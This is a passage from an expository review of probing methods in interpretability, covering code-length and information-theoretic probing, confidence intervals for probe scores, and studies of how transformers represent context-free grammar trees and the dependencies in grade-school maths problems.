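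One way to include that cost is the online code. Alice sends a first small block of $t_1$ labels without any help from a probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits each if there are $K$ possible labels. She and Bob then train identical probes on that block, and she uses hers to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all $t_S$ labels. The total is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_i(y_j \mid h_j),$$

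where $y_j$ is a label, $h_j$ is the matching hidden state, and $p_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels. If a probe can pick up the property from a few examples, the code is short. Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags | Code length in kilobits, real / random tags |
|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 |
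| First layer | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 |

On the word embeddings, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones. This makes sense, because an embedding identifies the word but not its context, so it can't show whether "love" is a noun or a verb. Yet the random tags needed a much longer code, since the probe had to be trained on most words before it could predict their tags.

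Voita and Titov also used a variational code, which includes the length of the description of the probe's parameters and removes units the probe doesn't need. This code gave the same ordering. For the first layer, it cut the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 with the real tags, and to 272 and 260 with the random ones. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes these two codes as the standard methods.

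Code length also separated trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy did. In a second set of part-of-speech experiments, the first layer of the trained network gave 97.8 per cent accuracy and an online code of 192 kilobits, compared with 95.7 per cent and 294 kilobits for the untrained network.

Code length and selectivity rank ELMo's first two layers differently. The real tags need fewer bits on the first layer than on the second. The random tags do too, which agrees with Hewitt and Liang's point that the first layer makes words easier to identify. The second layer can therefore have higher selectivity even though the real tags are easier to learn from the first. Code length still requires judgement, because it depends on the kind of probe and its training.

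### If the hidden states lose nothing, what can a probe find?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the idea that a probe should be simple. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between the label $T$ and the hidden state $R$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

Here $H(T)$ is the average number of bits needed to specify the label, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the number still needed by someone who knows the hidden state and uses it perfectly. With a real probe, the number still needed is at least as high, so the probe gives a lower bound on the information the hidden state carries about the label. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so researchers should use the best probe they can train, however complex. In this view, a probe learning the task is no different from a hidden state encoding it.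 Pimentel and colleagues also object that maximising selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language.

Processing a sentence cannot add information about it. If no two sentences produce the same hidden states, no information is lost either, because the sentence could in principle be recovered from them. The hidden states then contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence does. By the same argument, any network that keeps different bracket strings distinct, even an untrained one, contains all the information about their depth. A perfect probe could recover depth from any such network, so its success would reveal nothing about what the network had learned.

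Measurements by Pimentel and colleagues show that real probes are far from perfect. They compared the transformer BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context. In English, the part-of-speech tags carried 3.61 bits of information, of which the probes left 0.23 unexplained with BERT and 0.39 with fastText. In Basque, the probes left 0.36 bits unexplained with BERT and 0.29 with fastText. The Basque result would mean that BERT contained less information about the tags than the words alone, which the theory rules out. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this result to limited training data and conclude that researchers need a precise measure of how easily a probe can extract information.

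Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had proposed a candidate. They give the example of intercepted messages in code. In the classical theory, the messages contain the enemy's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. For anyone else, they contain almost nothing usable. Xu and colleagues therefore restrict the observer to a set $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted predictors:

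$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R).$$

The last term is the lowest average log loss, in bits, that any predictor in $\mathcal{V}$ can achieve given the hidden state, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T)$ is the lowest without it. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, the difference is mutual information again. If it contains only linear probes, the difference measures how much information a weighted sum can extract. Processing can increase that amount, just as decryption makes a message more useful. A transformer that makes depth readable by a weighted sum has therefore increased the amount that can be extracted this way, even though the string already determined the depth. (The V-probing that Ye and colleagues use on maths problems is unrelated.)

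This answers the objection, but every result is relative to the chosen set of probes. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) treats that choice as a hypothesis about how the model encodes the property. To revisit the question of ELMo's layers, the researchers trained one probe on the word embedding alone and another on the embedding together with the hidden state, then subtracted the first score from the second. The difference measures only what the hidden state adds to the embedding.

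For fine-grained part-of-speech tags, the usual comparison probes each layer without the embedding. It put the first layer 0.20 bits above the embeddings and the second layer 0.16 bits above them. The new method gave 0.21 and 0.20. Most of the apparent difference between the layers therefore came from information that the word embedding already supplied.

*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) revised the earlier theory by limiting the data from which the probe can learn. A probe trained on very little data can make worse predictions with BERT's hidden states than without them. The paper's measure approaches that of Xu and colleagues when the data is unlimited and the kind of probe is restricted.

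### How uncertain is a probe's score?

Suppose a probe labels 94 per cent of 2,000 test tokens correctly, and the tokens come from 100 sequences of 20 tokens each. If the tokens were independent, the standard error would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.94 \times 0.06}{2000}} \approx 0.0053,$$

or about 0.5 percentage points. But errors tend to cluster, because a sequence that confuses the probe at one token is likely to confuse it at others. Suppose the correlation between being right at one token and being right at another in the same sequence is 0.3. The variance then grows by a factor of

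$$1 + (20 - 1) \times 0.3 = 6.7.$$

Statisticians call this factor the design effect, and *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies the same formula to benchmark questions grouped by subject. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of 6.7, which raises it to about 1.4 points. The 2,000 tokens provide only as much information as about 300 independent ones, and the 95 per cent confidence interval widens from 93.0–95.0 to 91.3–96.7. If guessing from position alone scored 92 per cent, only the narrower interval would exclude that score. Corrections of this size are realistic. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for evaluating language models, cites work in which allowing for repeated answers to the same question more than tripled the standard error.

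Researchers can also estimate the uncertainty without assuming a particular correlation. In a cluster bootstrap, they draw 100 sequences at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recompute the accuracy. They do this thousands of times and take the range of the middle 95 per cent of the results. They draw whole sequences because drawing single tokens would ignore the correlation again, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains. For a model of protein structure, *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) resamples whole proteins for the same reason.

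Intervals based on test tokens don't include the uncertainty that comes from training the probe. With one random seed, Voita and Titov's probe scored 97.48 per cent on ELMo's first layer and 97.31 on the second. With another seed, it scored 97.38 and 97.48, reversing the order even though the test set had more than 56,000 words. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes training probes from 100 seeds and keeping the best, and the main source of uncertainty there is the random choice of seeds.

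Even a very precise score describes only one trained model. For a general claim about transformers trained on a task, the sample size is the number of models. In Sharma and colleagues' bracket study, for example, one model differed from the others.

### What changes when the latent variables are known

A synthetic task removes several of these difficulties. The labels are exact, and researchers can generate 2,000 sequences and test one token from each, which brings the standard error in the example back to about 0.5 points. They can also generate test strings in which depth no longer correlates with position or with the density of opening brackets, to check which of these quantities the probe decodes.

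Finding a good control task is harder. Sharma and colleagues' strings had 20 types of bracket, so only 40 bracket tokens. A probe could easily memorise a random label for each, and selectivity would be low for any property. *Refit the Probe* (2026) instead gives each string the labels of another string, and does this for brackets, the parity of bit strings, and the triangle symmetries that also appear in LEGO. Probes trained on these labels stayed within a quarter of a percentage point of the accuracy that position alone allows, while probes trained on the real labels scored between 94 and 100 per cent.

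This shows that the real scores do not come from position alone. But no probe of any size could predict another string's labels on new data, so the control does not test whether the probe could have learned to compute parity by itself. The random-network baseline is more useful for that, because the probe has the same rule to learn but gets no help from the model's training. If the score is much higher on the trained model, training has made the property easier to read.

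## How do transformers parse a recursive grammar?

Brackets are a simple case of nesting. A context-free grammar can describe much more varied nesting, including most of the syntax of natural languages and programming languages. It is a set of rules for replacing symbols. To generate a string, a program starts with one symbol, the root, and keeps replacing symbols until only terminals remain. Terminals are symbols that have no replacement rules. All other symbols are nonterminals, and each produces a stretch of the finished string. The grammar is context-free because a symbol's rules are the same whatever surrounds it.

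Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on such grammars in the first part of *Physics of Language Models*. One of their grammars contains these three rules, in which 1 and 2 are terminals:

- 7 → 2 2 1
- 8 → 1 2
- 9 → 1 2 1

The record of which symbol produced which forms a tree, and parsing a string means recovering its tree.

### Why parsing needs dynamic programming

With these rules alone, the string `1 2 1 2 1 2` can only be parsed as 8 8 8, and `1 2 1 2 2 1` can only be parsed as 9 7. The strings have the same first four tokens, but the third token starts an 8 in one string and ends a 9 in the other. Local ambiguity means that a short stretch fits several trees, and only more distant tokens determine which tree is right. Brackets have no local ambiguity, and English has little. For example, in a grammar extracted from the Penn Treebank, a collection of hand-parsed English, an adverb followed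 by an adjective always belongs to an adjective phrase.

The number of ways to divide a string grows exponentially with its length, so a parser cannot try them all. Dynamic programming avoids this by working out each stretch once and storing the answer in a table. Let $D(i,j,a)$ be 1 if tokens $i+1$ to $j$ can come from symbol $a$, and 0 otherwise. For a rule $a \to b\,c$,

$$D(i,j,a) = 1 \quad \text{if} \quad D(i,k,b) = 1 \ \text{ and } \ D(k,j,c) = 1 \ \text{ for some } k.$$

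In `1 2 1 2 2 1`, the three rules give $D(0,3,9) = 1$ and $D(3,6,7) = 1$. The grammar also has the rule 11 → 9 7, so $D(0,6,11) = 1$, which means that 11 can produce the whole string. The table also contains $D(0,2,8) = 1$ and $D(2,4,8) = 1$. These entries are correct but don't lead to a parse of the whole string, because no symbol can produce the remaining `2 1`. An efficient version of this method takes a number of steps proportional to the cube of the string's length.

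A next-token model needs a second table, which records the symbols that may come next. Let $F(j,a)$ be 1 if symbol $a$ may follow the first $j$ tokens. If there is a rule $b \to c\,a$, and both $D(i,j,c)$ and $F(i,b)$ are 1, then $F(j,a)$ is 1. For example, if an 11 may start at the beginning of the string, then a 7 may follow `1 2 1`, so the next token may be 2. To predict how likely each token is, the model needs probabilities in place of the zeros and ones.

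### The cfg3 grammars

Allen-Zhu and Li's seven grammars, called cfg3, each have seven levels, with the root at level 1 and the terminals at level 7. Every rule replaces a symbol with two or three symbols from the next level, so a string can have up to $3^6 = 729$ tokens. The five hard grammars have only three symbols at each level below the root, which makes parsing harder because the same short sequences appear under many different parents. In the hardest grammar, cfg3f, each nonterminal has three or four rules, and the median string length is about 247 tokens. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that cfg3f can generate more than $10^{80}$ different strings.

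These grammars are recursive only in a loose sense. The same kind of rule applies at every level, but each level has its own symbols, so no symbol can appear inside another copy of itself. The nesting therefore never goes deeper than seven levels.

The main model was the smallest standard GPT-2, with 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and 86 million parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li trained it from scratch on 4.9 billion tokens of freshly generated strings. They also trained four variants with different attention mechanisms. Two use relative or rotary position information to make attention sensitive to the distance between tokens. The other two are deliberately limited. In one, the attention weights depend only on distance. In the other, each head takes a plain average over a fixed number of recent tokens, from 1 for the first head to 255 for the last.

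The models could usually complete a string without breaking a rule, although the standard GPT-2 struggled on the hardest grammars. On cfg3f, the KL divergence between its predictions and the true probabilities was 0.0046, compared with 0.0004 for the model with relative attention and 0.0011 even for the model with plain averaging. Cfg3f is near the limit of what a network of this size can learn, whereas a GPT-2 with only 135,000 parameters produced valid strings about 95 per cent of the time for the grammar from the Penn Treebank.

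The models also learned versions of the grammar in which each terminal stands for a set of words, as "noun" does in English. The embeddings of words from the same set became similar, so the models had learned these word classes without labels.

### Reading the tree from the hidden states

Every token has one ancestor at each level of the tree, and Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether a linear probe could name it. A probe that reads only the token's own hidden state cannot always succeed. After the first token of `1 2 1 2 2 1`, a model that reads from left to right has no way of knowing whether it is in an 8 or a 9. So their probe combines the hidden states of the whole string:

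$$G_i(x) = \sum_{r,k} w_{r,i,k}\, f_r(E_k(x)).$$

Here $E_k(x)$ is the hidden state at position $k$ of string $x$ after the last layer. The probe has 16 linear functions $f_r$, each of which turns a hidden state into a score for every nonterminal. The weight $w_{r,i,k}$ determines how much position $k$ contributes to the prediction for position $i$.

The probe's formula resembles attention, except that its weights depend only on the positions $i$ and $k$. The weights are therefore the same for every string, and each score is a sum of hidden-state entries multiplied by constants. If the weights depended on the hidden states, as in ordinary attention, the probe would not be linear and might do part of the parsing itself.

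On cfg3f, the probe named the right ancestor for these percentages of tokens:

| Network | Level 6 (near the tokens) | Level 5 | Level 4 | Level 3 | Level 2 (near the root) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 100 | 97.6 | 94.3 | 88.4 | 85.9 |
| GPT-2, relative attention | 100 | 97.5 | 94.8 | 92.9 | 93.5 |
| GPT-2, rotary attention | 100 | 97.7 | 95.2 | 93.3 | 94.2 |
| GPT-2, distance-only attention | 100 | 97.9 | 95.6 | 93.5 | 93.9 |
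| GPT-2, plain averaging | 100 | 98.2 | 95.8 | 93.2 | 93.5 |
| DeBERTa | 100 | 99.6 | 96.3 | 84.0 | 77.5 |
| Untrained network | 71.3 | 49.9 | 44.6 | 59.1 | 68.6 |

With three symbols per level, blind guessing would be right about a third of the time, so the probe recovers considerable information from an untrained network. At levels near the tokens, a few neighbouring tokens often narrow down the parent. At levels near the root, position probably helps. In the grammar containing the three rules above, three of the root's four rules start with the same symbol, so a probe can often guess an early token's level-2 ancestor from its position alone.

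At level 4, the probe scored about 50 points higher on the trained standard GPT-2 than on the untrained network, but at level 2 the gap was only 17 points. The probe also predicted whether a token is the last one of a subtree (a symbol and everything it produces). For level 2, it was right 99.7 per cent of the time on the trained network, but also 99.4 per cent of the time on the untrained one, because very few tokens end such a large subtree.

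DeBERTa is a BERT-type model, trained to fill in missing tokens using the text on both sides. It did better than the GPT models at level 5 and worse near the root. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that the model can usually predict a missing token from the 20 or so tokens around it, so this training does little to make it represent the top of the tree.

### Where the model keeps a subtree's symbol

The probe can read the whole string, so it uses hidden states from later positions, which a left-to-right model does not yet have when it makes a prediction. Allen-Zhu and Li avoided most of this problem with a stricter probe. They set all the weights to zero except those for the position itself or, in a second version, for the position and its immediate neighbours. They tested this probe only where a subtree ends, the earliest point at which the subtree's symbol could be determined. It still predicted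 the symbol accurately for the GPT models but failed for DeBERTa at levels near the root. For a GPT model reading `1 2 1 2 2 1`, this would mean that the hidden state at the third token encodes the 9 and the one at the sixth encodes the 7.

Levels near the tokens became readable in earlier layers and earlier in training than levels near the root. After 2,500 of the 100,000 training steps, the full probe on the standard GPT-2 scored 99.5 per cent at level 6 but only 68.7 per cent at level 2, about the same as on an untrained network. The probe results also held for a second family of grammars whose trees have branches of unequal length. Allen-Zhu and Li did not probe two further families in which many strings have several valid trees, because a token in such a string has no single correct ancestor.

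### Attention between the ends of subtrees

If position 3 holds the 9 and position 6 holds the 7, a model needs information from position 3 to build the 11 at position 6. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore looked for attention from the end of one subtree to the end of the one before it.

Attention depends strongly on distance, even in the standard GPT-2, and some heads look only a few tokens back. The end of the previous subtree is often close by, so it would get a lot of attention for that reason alone. To remove this effect, they computed each head's average attention at every distance and subtracted it:

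$$B_{j \to i} = A_{j \to i} - \overline{A}_{j-i},$$

where $A_{j \to i}$ is the attention weight from position $j$ to position $i$, and $\overline{A}_{j-i}$ is that head's average weight for all pairs of positions equally far apart. A positive value means that the head attends to position $i$ more than its distance would predict.

The corrected attention was highest for tokens that end a subtree and dropped sharply one token to either side. It was higher still when the attending token also ended a subtree. Among such pairs, it was strongest for the nearest end at each level and weakened as more subtrees lay in between. Different layers specialised in different levels. Both tables require these links, because $D$ joins neighbouring subtrees and $F$ refers back to the point where a larger subtree began.

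The correction removes the average effect of distance but not the effect of the tokens themselves. If some tokens end subtrees more often than others, a head that attends more to those tokens wherever they occur will also seem to attend more to the ends of subtrees.

### Do the models run dynamic programming?

Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that their models "largely mimic dynamic programming". They do not claim to have identified a particular algorithm. A dynamic program can fill in its table in a vast number of orders, and it can break up rules with three symbols in different ways. They argue that every version has to store the symbols on the correct tree and combine neighbouring subtrees, and they report finding signs of both. In the abstract of their 2025 version, they write more carefully that attention patterns "align closely" with the flow of information in such algorithms.

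That narrower claim is well supported, but other methods would produce the same evidence. A parser that guessed one tree and corrected it when necessary, for example, would also end up with the right symbols at the ends of subtrees. Dynamic programming differs in that it also keeps candidates that may later fail, such as the 8 at the start of `1 2 1 2 2 1`. Allen-Zhu and Li probed only for symbols on the correct tree, reasoning that those symbols are enough to prove a string valid. Probing for the failed candidates would be a better test, because a model that reads from left to right cannot determine in advance which candidates will survive.

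The model with plain averaging also weakens the attention argument. None of its heads can single out the end of a subtree, yet the probe recovered the tree from its hidden states about as well as it did for the model with relative attention. A network can therefore encode the tree without links between subtree ends, though these links may help, since the model with relative attention predicted the next token more accurately.

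When Allen-Zhu and Li randomly replaced about 15 per cent of the tokens in the opening of a string, models trained on clean strings produced a continuation that fitted the original opening only about 30 per cent of the time. Including errors in a tenth of the training strings raised this to between 60 and 82 per cent, depending on the kind of error. A table of zeros and ones would have no valid entry for most damaged openings, so the models trained with errors must tolerate small departures from the grammar, perhaps by giving errors a small probability.

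The main evidence is also correlational. Allen-Zhu and Li did not change the hidden states to see whether the predictions would change too, and they trained each model only once. Studies of simpler languages have tried interventions. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) describes changing features that correlate with parts of speech in models trained on formal grammars. In one of these grammars, only a noun can follow an adjective, so strengthening an "adjective" feature should make nouns more likely, and it did. *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2026) removes a probe's main direction from the hidden states of transformers trained on languages that require counting. It passes the changed states to the output without re-running the layers in between, so it cannot show whether those layers use the direction.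 Neither experiment tests whether a model combines small subtrees into larger ones.

Behaviour can sometimes provide stronger evidence than a probe. Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, trained transformers on strings of 16 tokens whose tree always has the same shape. For such strings, an algorithm called belief propagation can calculate the exact probability of every hidden symbol. They trained some models on data without the dependencies at the upper levels of the tree, then tested them on data with all the dependencies. Belief propagation designed for the training data makes predictable mistakes on this test. The transformers had the same accuracy as that algorithm, and their probabilities closely matched its probabilities.

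This is good evidence that the models compute the same function as the algorithm, though perhaps by different steps. The tree has a fixed shape, so these models never have to determine which tokens belong together, which is the hard part of cfg3. Garnier-Brun and colleagues write that earlier probing of context-free grammars, including Allen-Zhu and Li's, had not produced a fully plausible account of how the architecture could carry out the algorithm.

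### What a transformer can represent and what training finds

Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026) give such an account for a class of simpler grammars in *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*. They construct a transformer that parses from the tokens upwards, one level per layer. In each layer, an attention head gathers the symbols that belong to one parent, and an MLP looks up the parent in a stored list of rules. A linear probe could read the symbols from the transformer's hidden states.

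Nandakumar and colleagues present this as a theoretical framework for Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, but their theorem does not cover the cfg3 grammars. It requires all the rules for a symbol to have the same length, whereas cfg3 symbols can have rules of length two and three. The construction also needs a separate head in every layer for each possible tree shape, and cfg3 has an enormous number of shapes. Nandakumar and colleagues prove that a transformer can parse some grammars this way, and leave the circuits of trained models to future work.

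Ordinary transformers probably cannot parse every context-free language. In *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers*, Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026) note that, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot even recognise all regular languages, which are simpler. They prove that a transformer can recognise any context-free language if it repeats some of its layers a number of times that grows with the logarithm of the string's length $N$, and if the input includes up to about $N^6$ blank tokens as working space. If no string has more than one valid tree, about $N^3$ blank tokens are enough, with somewhat more repetition. These results are compatible with GPT-2's success on cfg3, where strings have at most 729 tokens and seven levels, but they mean that this success cannot show that GPT-2 has learned to parse in general.

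Experiments with truly recursive grammars suggest the same thing. In *Unraveling Syntax*, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2025) trained a small transformer on nested parentheses until its average error was very low, then tested it on unusually long inputs. The error stayed low on long but shallow inputs but grew as the nesting got deeper, even though the correct next-token probabilities were the same in every case. Deep strings are rare in the training data, so the model could have a low average error without having learned the rule. Schulz and colleagues suspect that suitable parameters exist even for a very small transformer, but that training fails to find them.

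*Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) proposes a way to learn the tree without ever seeing it. Its grammars have rules of length two and three, like cfg3, and the task is to name the symbol at the top of the tree. Short sequences that come from the same hidden symbol are correlated with the top symbol in the same way. A learner can therefore group sequences with matching correlations, treat each group as one symbol, and repeat the process one level up.

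Parley and colleagues use this method to calculate how much training data is needed. In one setting, the amount grows with the square of the number of symbols per level. Transformers and convolutional networks both followed this prediction on trees with two and three levels. However, these models received the right answer for every training string, and Parley and colleagues have not shown that ordinary training carries out the grouping steps. They leave next-token prediction, the task Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models on, to future work.

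## What has a model worked out before it writes its solution to a maths problem?

In many iGSM problems, several quantities can be calculated at the start, but some are irrelevant to the answer. A model that reliably begins with a useful one must have done some reasoning before it writes anything. In Part 2.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, Ye and colleagues tried to find out how much of this reasoning the model does.

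### Long problems and short solutions

The main model was a GPT-2 with 12 layers, rotary position information and hidden states of 768 numbers. One copy trained on the medium dataset and another on the hard one. Ye and colleagues tested each on 4,096 new problems per level of difficulty, and counted a solution as correct only if every line was right. With the question at the end of the problem, the models solved these percentages:

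| Dataset | Longest solutions in training | Test solutions of that length | A third longer | About half as long again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 15 operations | 99.1% | 91.8% | 76.8% |
| Hard | 21 operations | 99.4% | 94.4% | 82.8% |

The models had never seen solutions as long as those in the last two columns, so they cannot have recalled them whole. Davis (2024), in *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models*, finds this unimpressive because the longer problems contain the same kinds of sentence as the training problems. The drop in accuracy is steeper than length alone would explain. If every operation carried the same small risk of error, an accuracy of 99.1 per cent at 15 operations would imply about 98.6 per cent at 23. The medium model's method evidently becomes much less reliable outside the range it was trained on.

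The solutions were almost always as short as possible. On ordinary test problems, correct solutions contained at most 0.01 unnecessary operations on average, even at the greatest lengths. To provoke more unnecessary operations, Ye and colleagues generated problems as usual and then changed which quantity the question asked for. The resulting problems differ from the training data in the number of necessary quantities and in which quantities are necessary. On these problems, the average rose as high as 0.66 unnecessary operations per correct solution.

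Davis rejects most of the paper's claims but accepts that the models write the shortest solutions. He argues that they could not do this reliably without computing the entire solution first, but a model only needs to find one suitable quantity at a time, and it can search again before every line. In the example about Central High's backpacks, it could begin with the school daypacks in each dance studio once it had found that the total depends on the number of film studios, which depends on those daypacks. It need not yet have worked out that the school daypacks in each film studio matter too. Ye and colleagues used probes to investigate the separate question of whether the model has a full list of necessary quantities before it starts.

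### Six things to ask about a quantity

They defined six properties. The table shows how they apply to the backpack problem after the model has written five of the solution's six lines, with only the number of backpacks in Central High left to calculate.

| Property | What it means for quantity A | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | The answer requires A | True of everything except the film studios and dance studios in Riverview High |
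| Depends on | A depends on another quantity B, directly or through others | Central High's backpacks depend on the daypacks in each dance studio |
| Known | The solution has already calculated A | True of the backpacks in each film studio |
| Value | A's value from 0 to 22, or the code 23 if A is not yet known | 22 for the backpacks in each film studio, 23 for those in Central High |
| Can be computed next | The solution has already calculated everything A depends on | True of Central High's backpacks and Riverview High's film studios |
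| Necessary and next | A is necessary and can be computed next | True only of Central High's backpacks |

The number of film studios in Riverview High is 5 times the sum of two quantities already known. The model could calculate it next, but the answer doesn't depend on it. The number of dance studios there depends on Central High's total, so the model could not calculate it yet.

### Probing for a property of a named quantity

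An ordinary probe has a fixed list of outputs, such as 45 part-of-speech tags. In these maths problems, the quantities change from problem to problem, and there are around 100,000 possible names for them. Ye and colleagues therefore put a quantity's name into the model's input, a method they call V-probing (short for "variable probing").

To test whether the model has worked out if the number of daypacks in each dance studio is needed to answer the question, the researchers cut the text off after the question and append a start marker, the words "Dance Studio's School Daypack" and an end marker. A linear classifier then reads the frozen model's last-layer hidden state at the end marker. For "depends on", they cut the text off before the question and append the names of two quantities. For the other four properties, they cut it off at the end of a line of the solution, or just before the first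 line.

The model has never seen such input, so they also train a small change to its embeddings. The embedding $e_w$ of token $w$ becomes

$$e'_w = e_w + U c_w,$$

where $c_w$ is a list of 8 numbers for that token and $U$ is a matrix that all tokens share. This is a rank-8 change, meaning that every adjustment lies within the same 8 directions of the 768-dimensional space. Everything between the embeddings and the classifier stays frozen. The probe is small, but its training was not. On the medium dataset it took 100,000 steps, as many as the model's own training, with batches half the size.

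Always answering "false" would be right for 83 per cent of the dependency labels and 92 per cent of the "necessary and next" labels. The scores for true and false cases are therefore more informative than overall accuracy. These are for the medium dataset, with the question after the problem:

| Property | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on, true cases | 99.6% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
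| Depends on, false cases | 99.1% | 99.0% | 99.2% |
| Necessary, all cases | 99.8% | 98.7% | 94.7% |
| Necessary and next, true cases | 99.3% | 96.5% | 93.4% |
| Necessary and next, false cases | 99.5% | 99.2% | 99.1% |

Ye and colleagues ran the same probes on a randomly initialized transformer as a baseline. They report that the trained models scored high by comparison on all six properties, except on the longest problems, where the models' solutions are also wrong more often.

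### Dependencies that the question does not need

The dependency probe runs before the question appears, when the text does not yet show which quantities will matter. It scored above 99 per cent on the medium dataset, in both true and false cases, even for quantities that turned out to be unnecessary. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model works out the dependencies between every pair of quantities before it reads the question. They contrast this with people, who usually start from the question and work backwards. They call the model's behaviour a skill beyond what the training data require, since the training solutions never calculate an unnecessary quantity, and perhaps an early sign of how general intelligence could arise.

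Davis replies that the model is trained to predict the next token, and that knowing the dependencies probably helps with that. This is plausible when the question comes last, because the question could be about any quantity. A quantity is necessary exactly when the answer depends on it, so a model that had already worked out all the dependencies could pick out the necessary quantities as soon as it read the question.

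His reply is less convincing for the models that read the question first, which could ignore irrelevant quantities from the start. On the medium dataset, the probe still scored between 97.8 and 99.4 per cent on the dependencies of unnecessary quantities. However, both sides assume that the model had computed these dependencies before the probe predicted them.

### Seeing mistakes before the model makes them

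Ye and colleagues then compared the probes' errors with the models' own. On re-asked problems, they looked at the unnecessary quantities that appeared in otherwise correct solutions, and checked what the necessity probe had predicted for them before the first line. In wrong solutions, they took the first wrong quantity and checked the other two probes at the end of the previous line. With the question after the problem, the results were:

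| Probe | Dataset | Accuracy on all quantities | Accuracy on quantities the model wrongly wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Medium, re-asked | 93–96% | 32–49% |
| Necessary | Hard, re-asked | 90–92% | 17–24% |
| Can be computed next | Medium | 99% | 70–76% |
| Can be computed next | Hard | 99% | 57–64% |
| Necessary and next | Medium | 99% | 42–52% |
| Necessary and next | Hard | 98–99% | 41–47% |

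When a model wrote an unnecessary quantity, the probe had classed it as necessary between 51 and 83 per cent of the time. These mistakes could often be detected before the model had written a word, so they could not have come from chance in generating the text. The evidence about wrong solutions is weaker, and those errors can be detected only one line ahead. Ye and colleagues write that they come mainly from the model wrongly treating a quantity as ready to compute, but the "can be computed next" probe correctly classed most of the wrong quantities as not ready. Davis objects that none of this explains why the model misjudges a quantity.

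The comparison also starts from the mistakes the model made, so it doesn't show how often the probe's errors precede a mistake. Anyone using the probe as an alarm would need to know this, and it probably doesn't happen very often. On the re-asked hard problems with 21 operations, the probe misjudged about a tenth of all quantities, while correct solutions contained 0.34 unnecessary quantities on average. A problem with 20 quantities would therefore have about two misjudgements, most of them with no visible effect on the solution.

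Some of these errors may come from the probe rather than the model. *Whack a mole with a broken hammer*, a forum post, describes a way to check. The model in that experiment reads about failed attempts to access an account, which locks after the third. A probe often could not tell two failures from three, so the experimenters trained two new probes on separate halves of the data. If the model had stored a wrong count, both probes should have found it. They agreed in only 34 per cent of cases, which suggests that the model kept no count and the probes were guessing. Two separately trained V-probes could test iGSM models in the same way.

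### Depth and width

Ye and colleagues also trained models with different numbers of layers. In their introduction, they highlight a model with 16 layers and a width of 576, which solves harder problems than one with 4 layers and a width of 1,920, although the second has twice as many parameters. According to their list of models, however, the one with a width of 576 has 20 layers, and the 16-layer model of similar size has a width of 640. Both are far better than the 4-layer model, as these results for the hard dataset show:

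| Layers | Width | Relative size | 21 operations | 28 operations | 32 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,920 | 2 | 71.7% | 46.3% | 27.3% |
| 8 | 960 | 1 | 99.1% | 94.6% | 82.2% |
| 12 | 768 | 1 | 99.5% | 96.0% | 84.3% |
| 16 | 640 | 1 | 99.6% | 97.0% | 88.5% |
| 20 | 576 | 1 | 99.8% | 97.0% | 87.4% |

Each score is the best across two training runs and two ways of generating the solution. Most of the improvement comes between 4 and 8 layers, and going from 16 to 20 layers doesn't improve the score at 32 operations. The results are good evidence that 4 layers are too few for this task, but much weaker evidence that adding more layers keeps improving the scores.

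To explain the effect, Ye and colleagues ran the necessity probe on every layer and grouped the necessary quantities by their distance from the question. In the backpack problem, the film studios in Central High are one step away and the school daypacks in each film studio are two steps away. The probe was good at identifying necessary quantities close to the question in early layers, and could also identify distant ones in later layers. This suggests that the model traces dependencies outwards from the question through successive layers.

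Ye and colleagues point out in their slides that even when a model writes out its solution, choosing the first line may take several steps of hidden reasoning. Fewer layers might be enough if the training solutions also spelled out the reasoning backwards from the question. Ye and colleagues also say that a model does not necessarily need one layer for each step it traces. Davis thinks this qualification makes the result of little interest, though the 4-layer model's poor scores still need an explanation.

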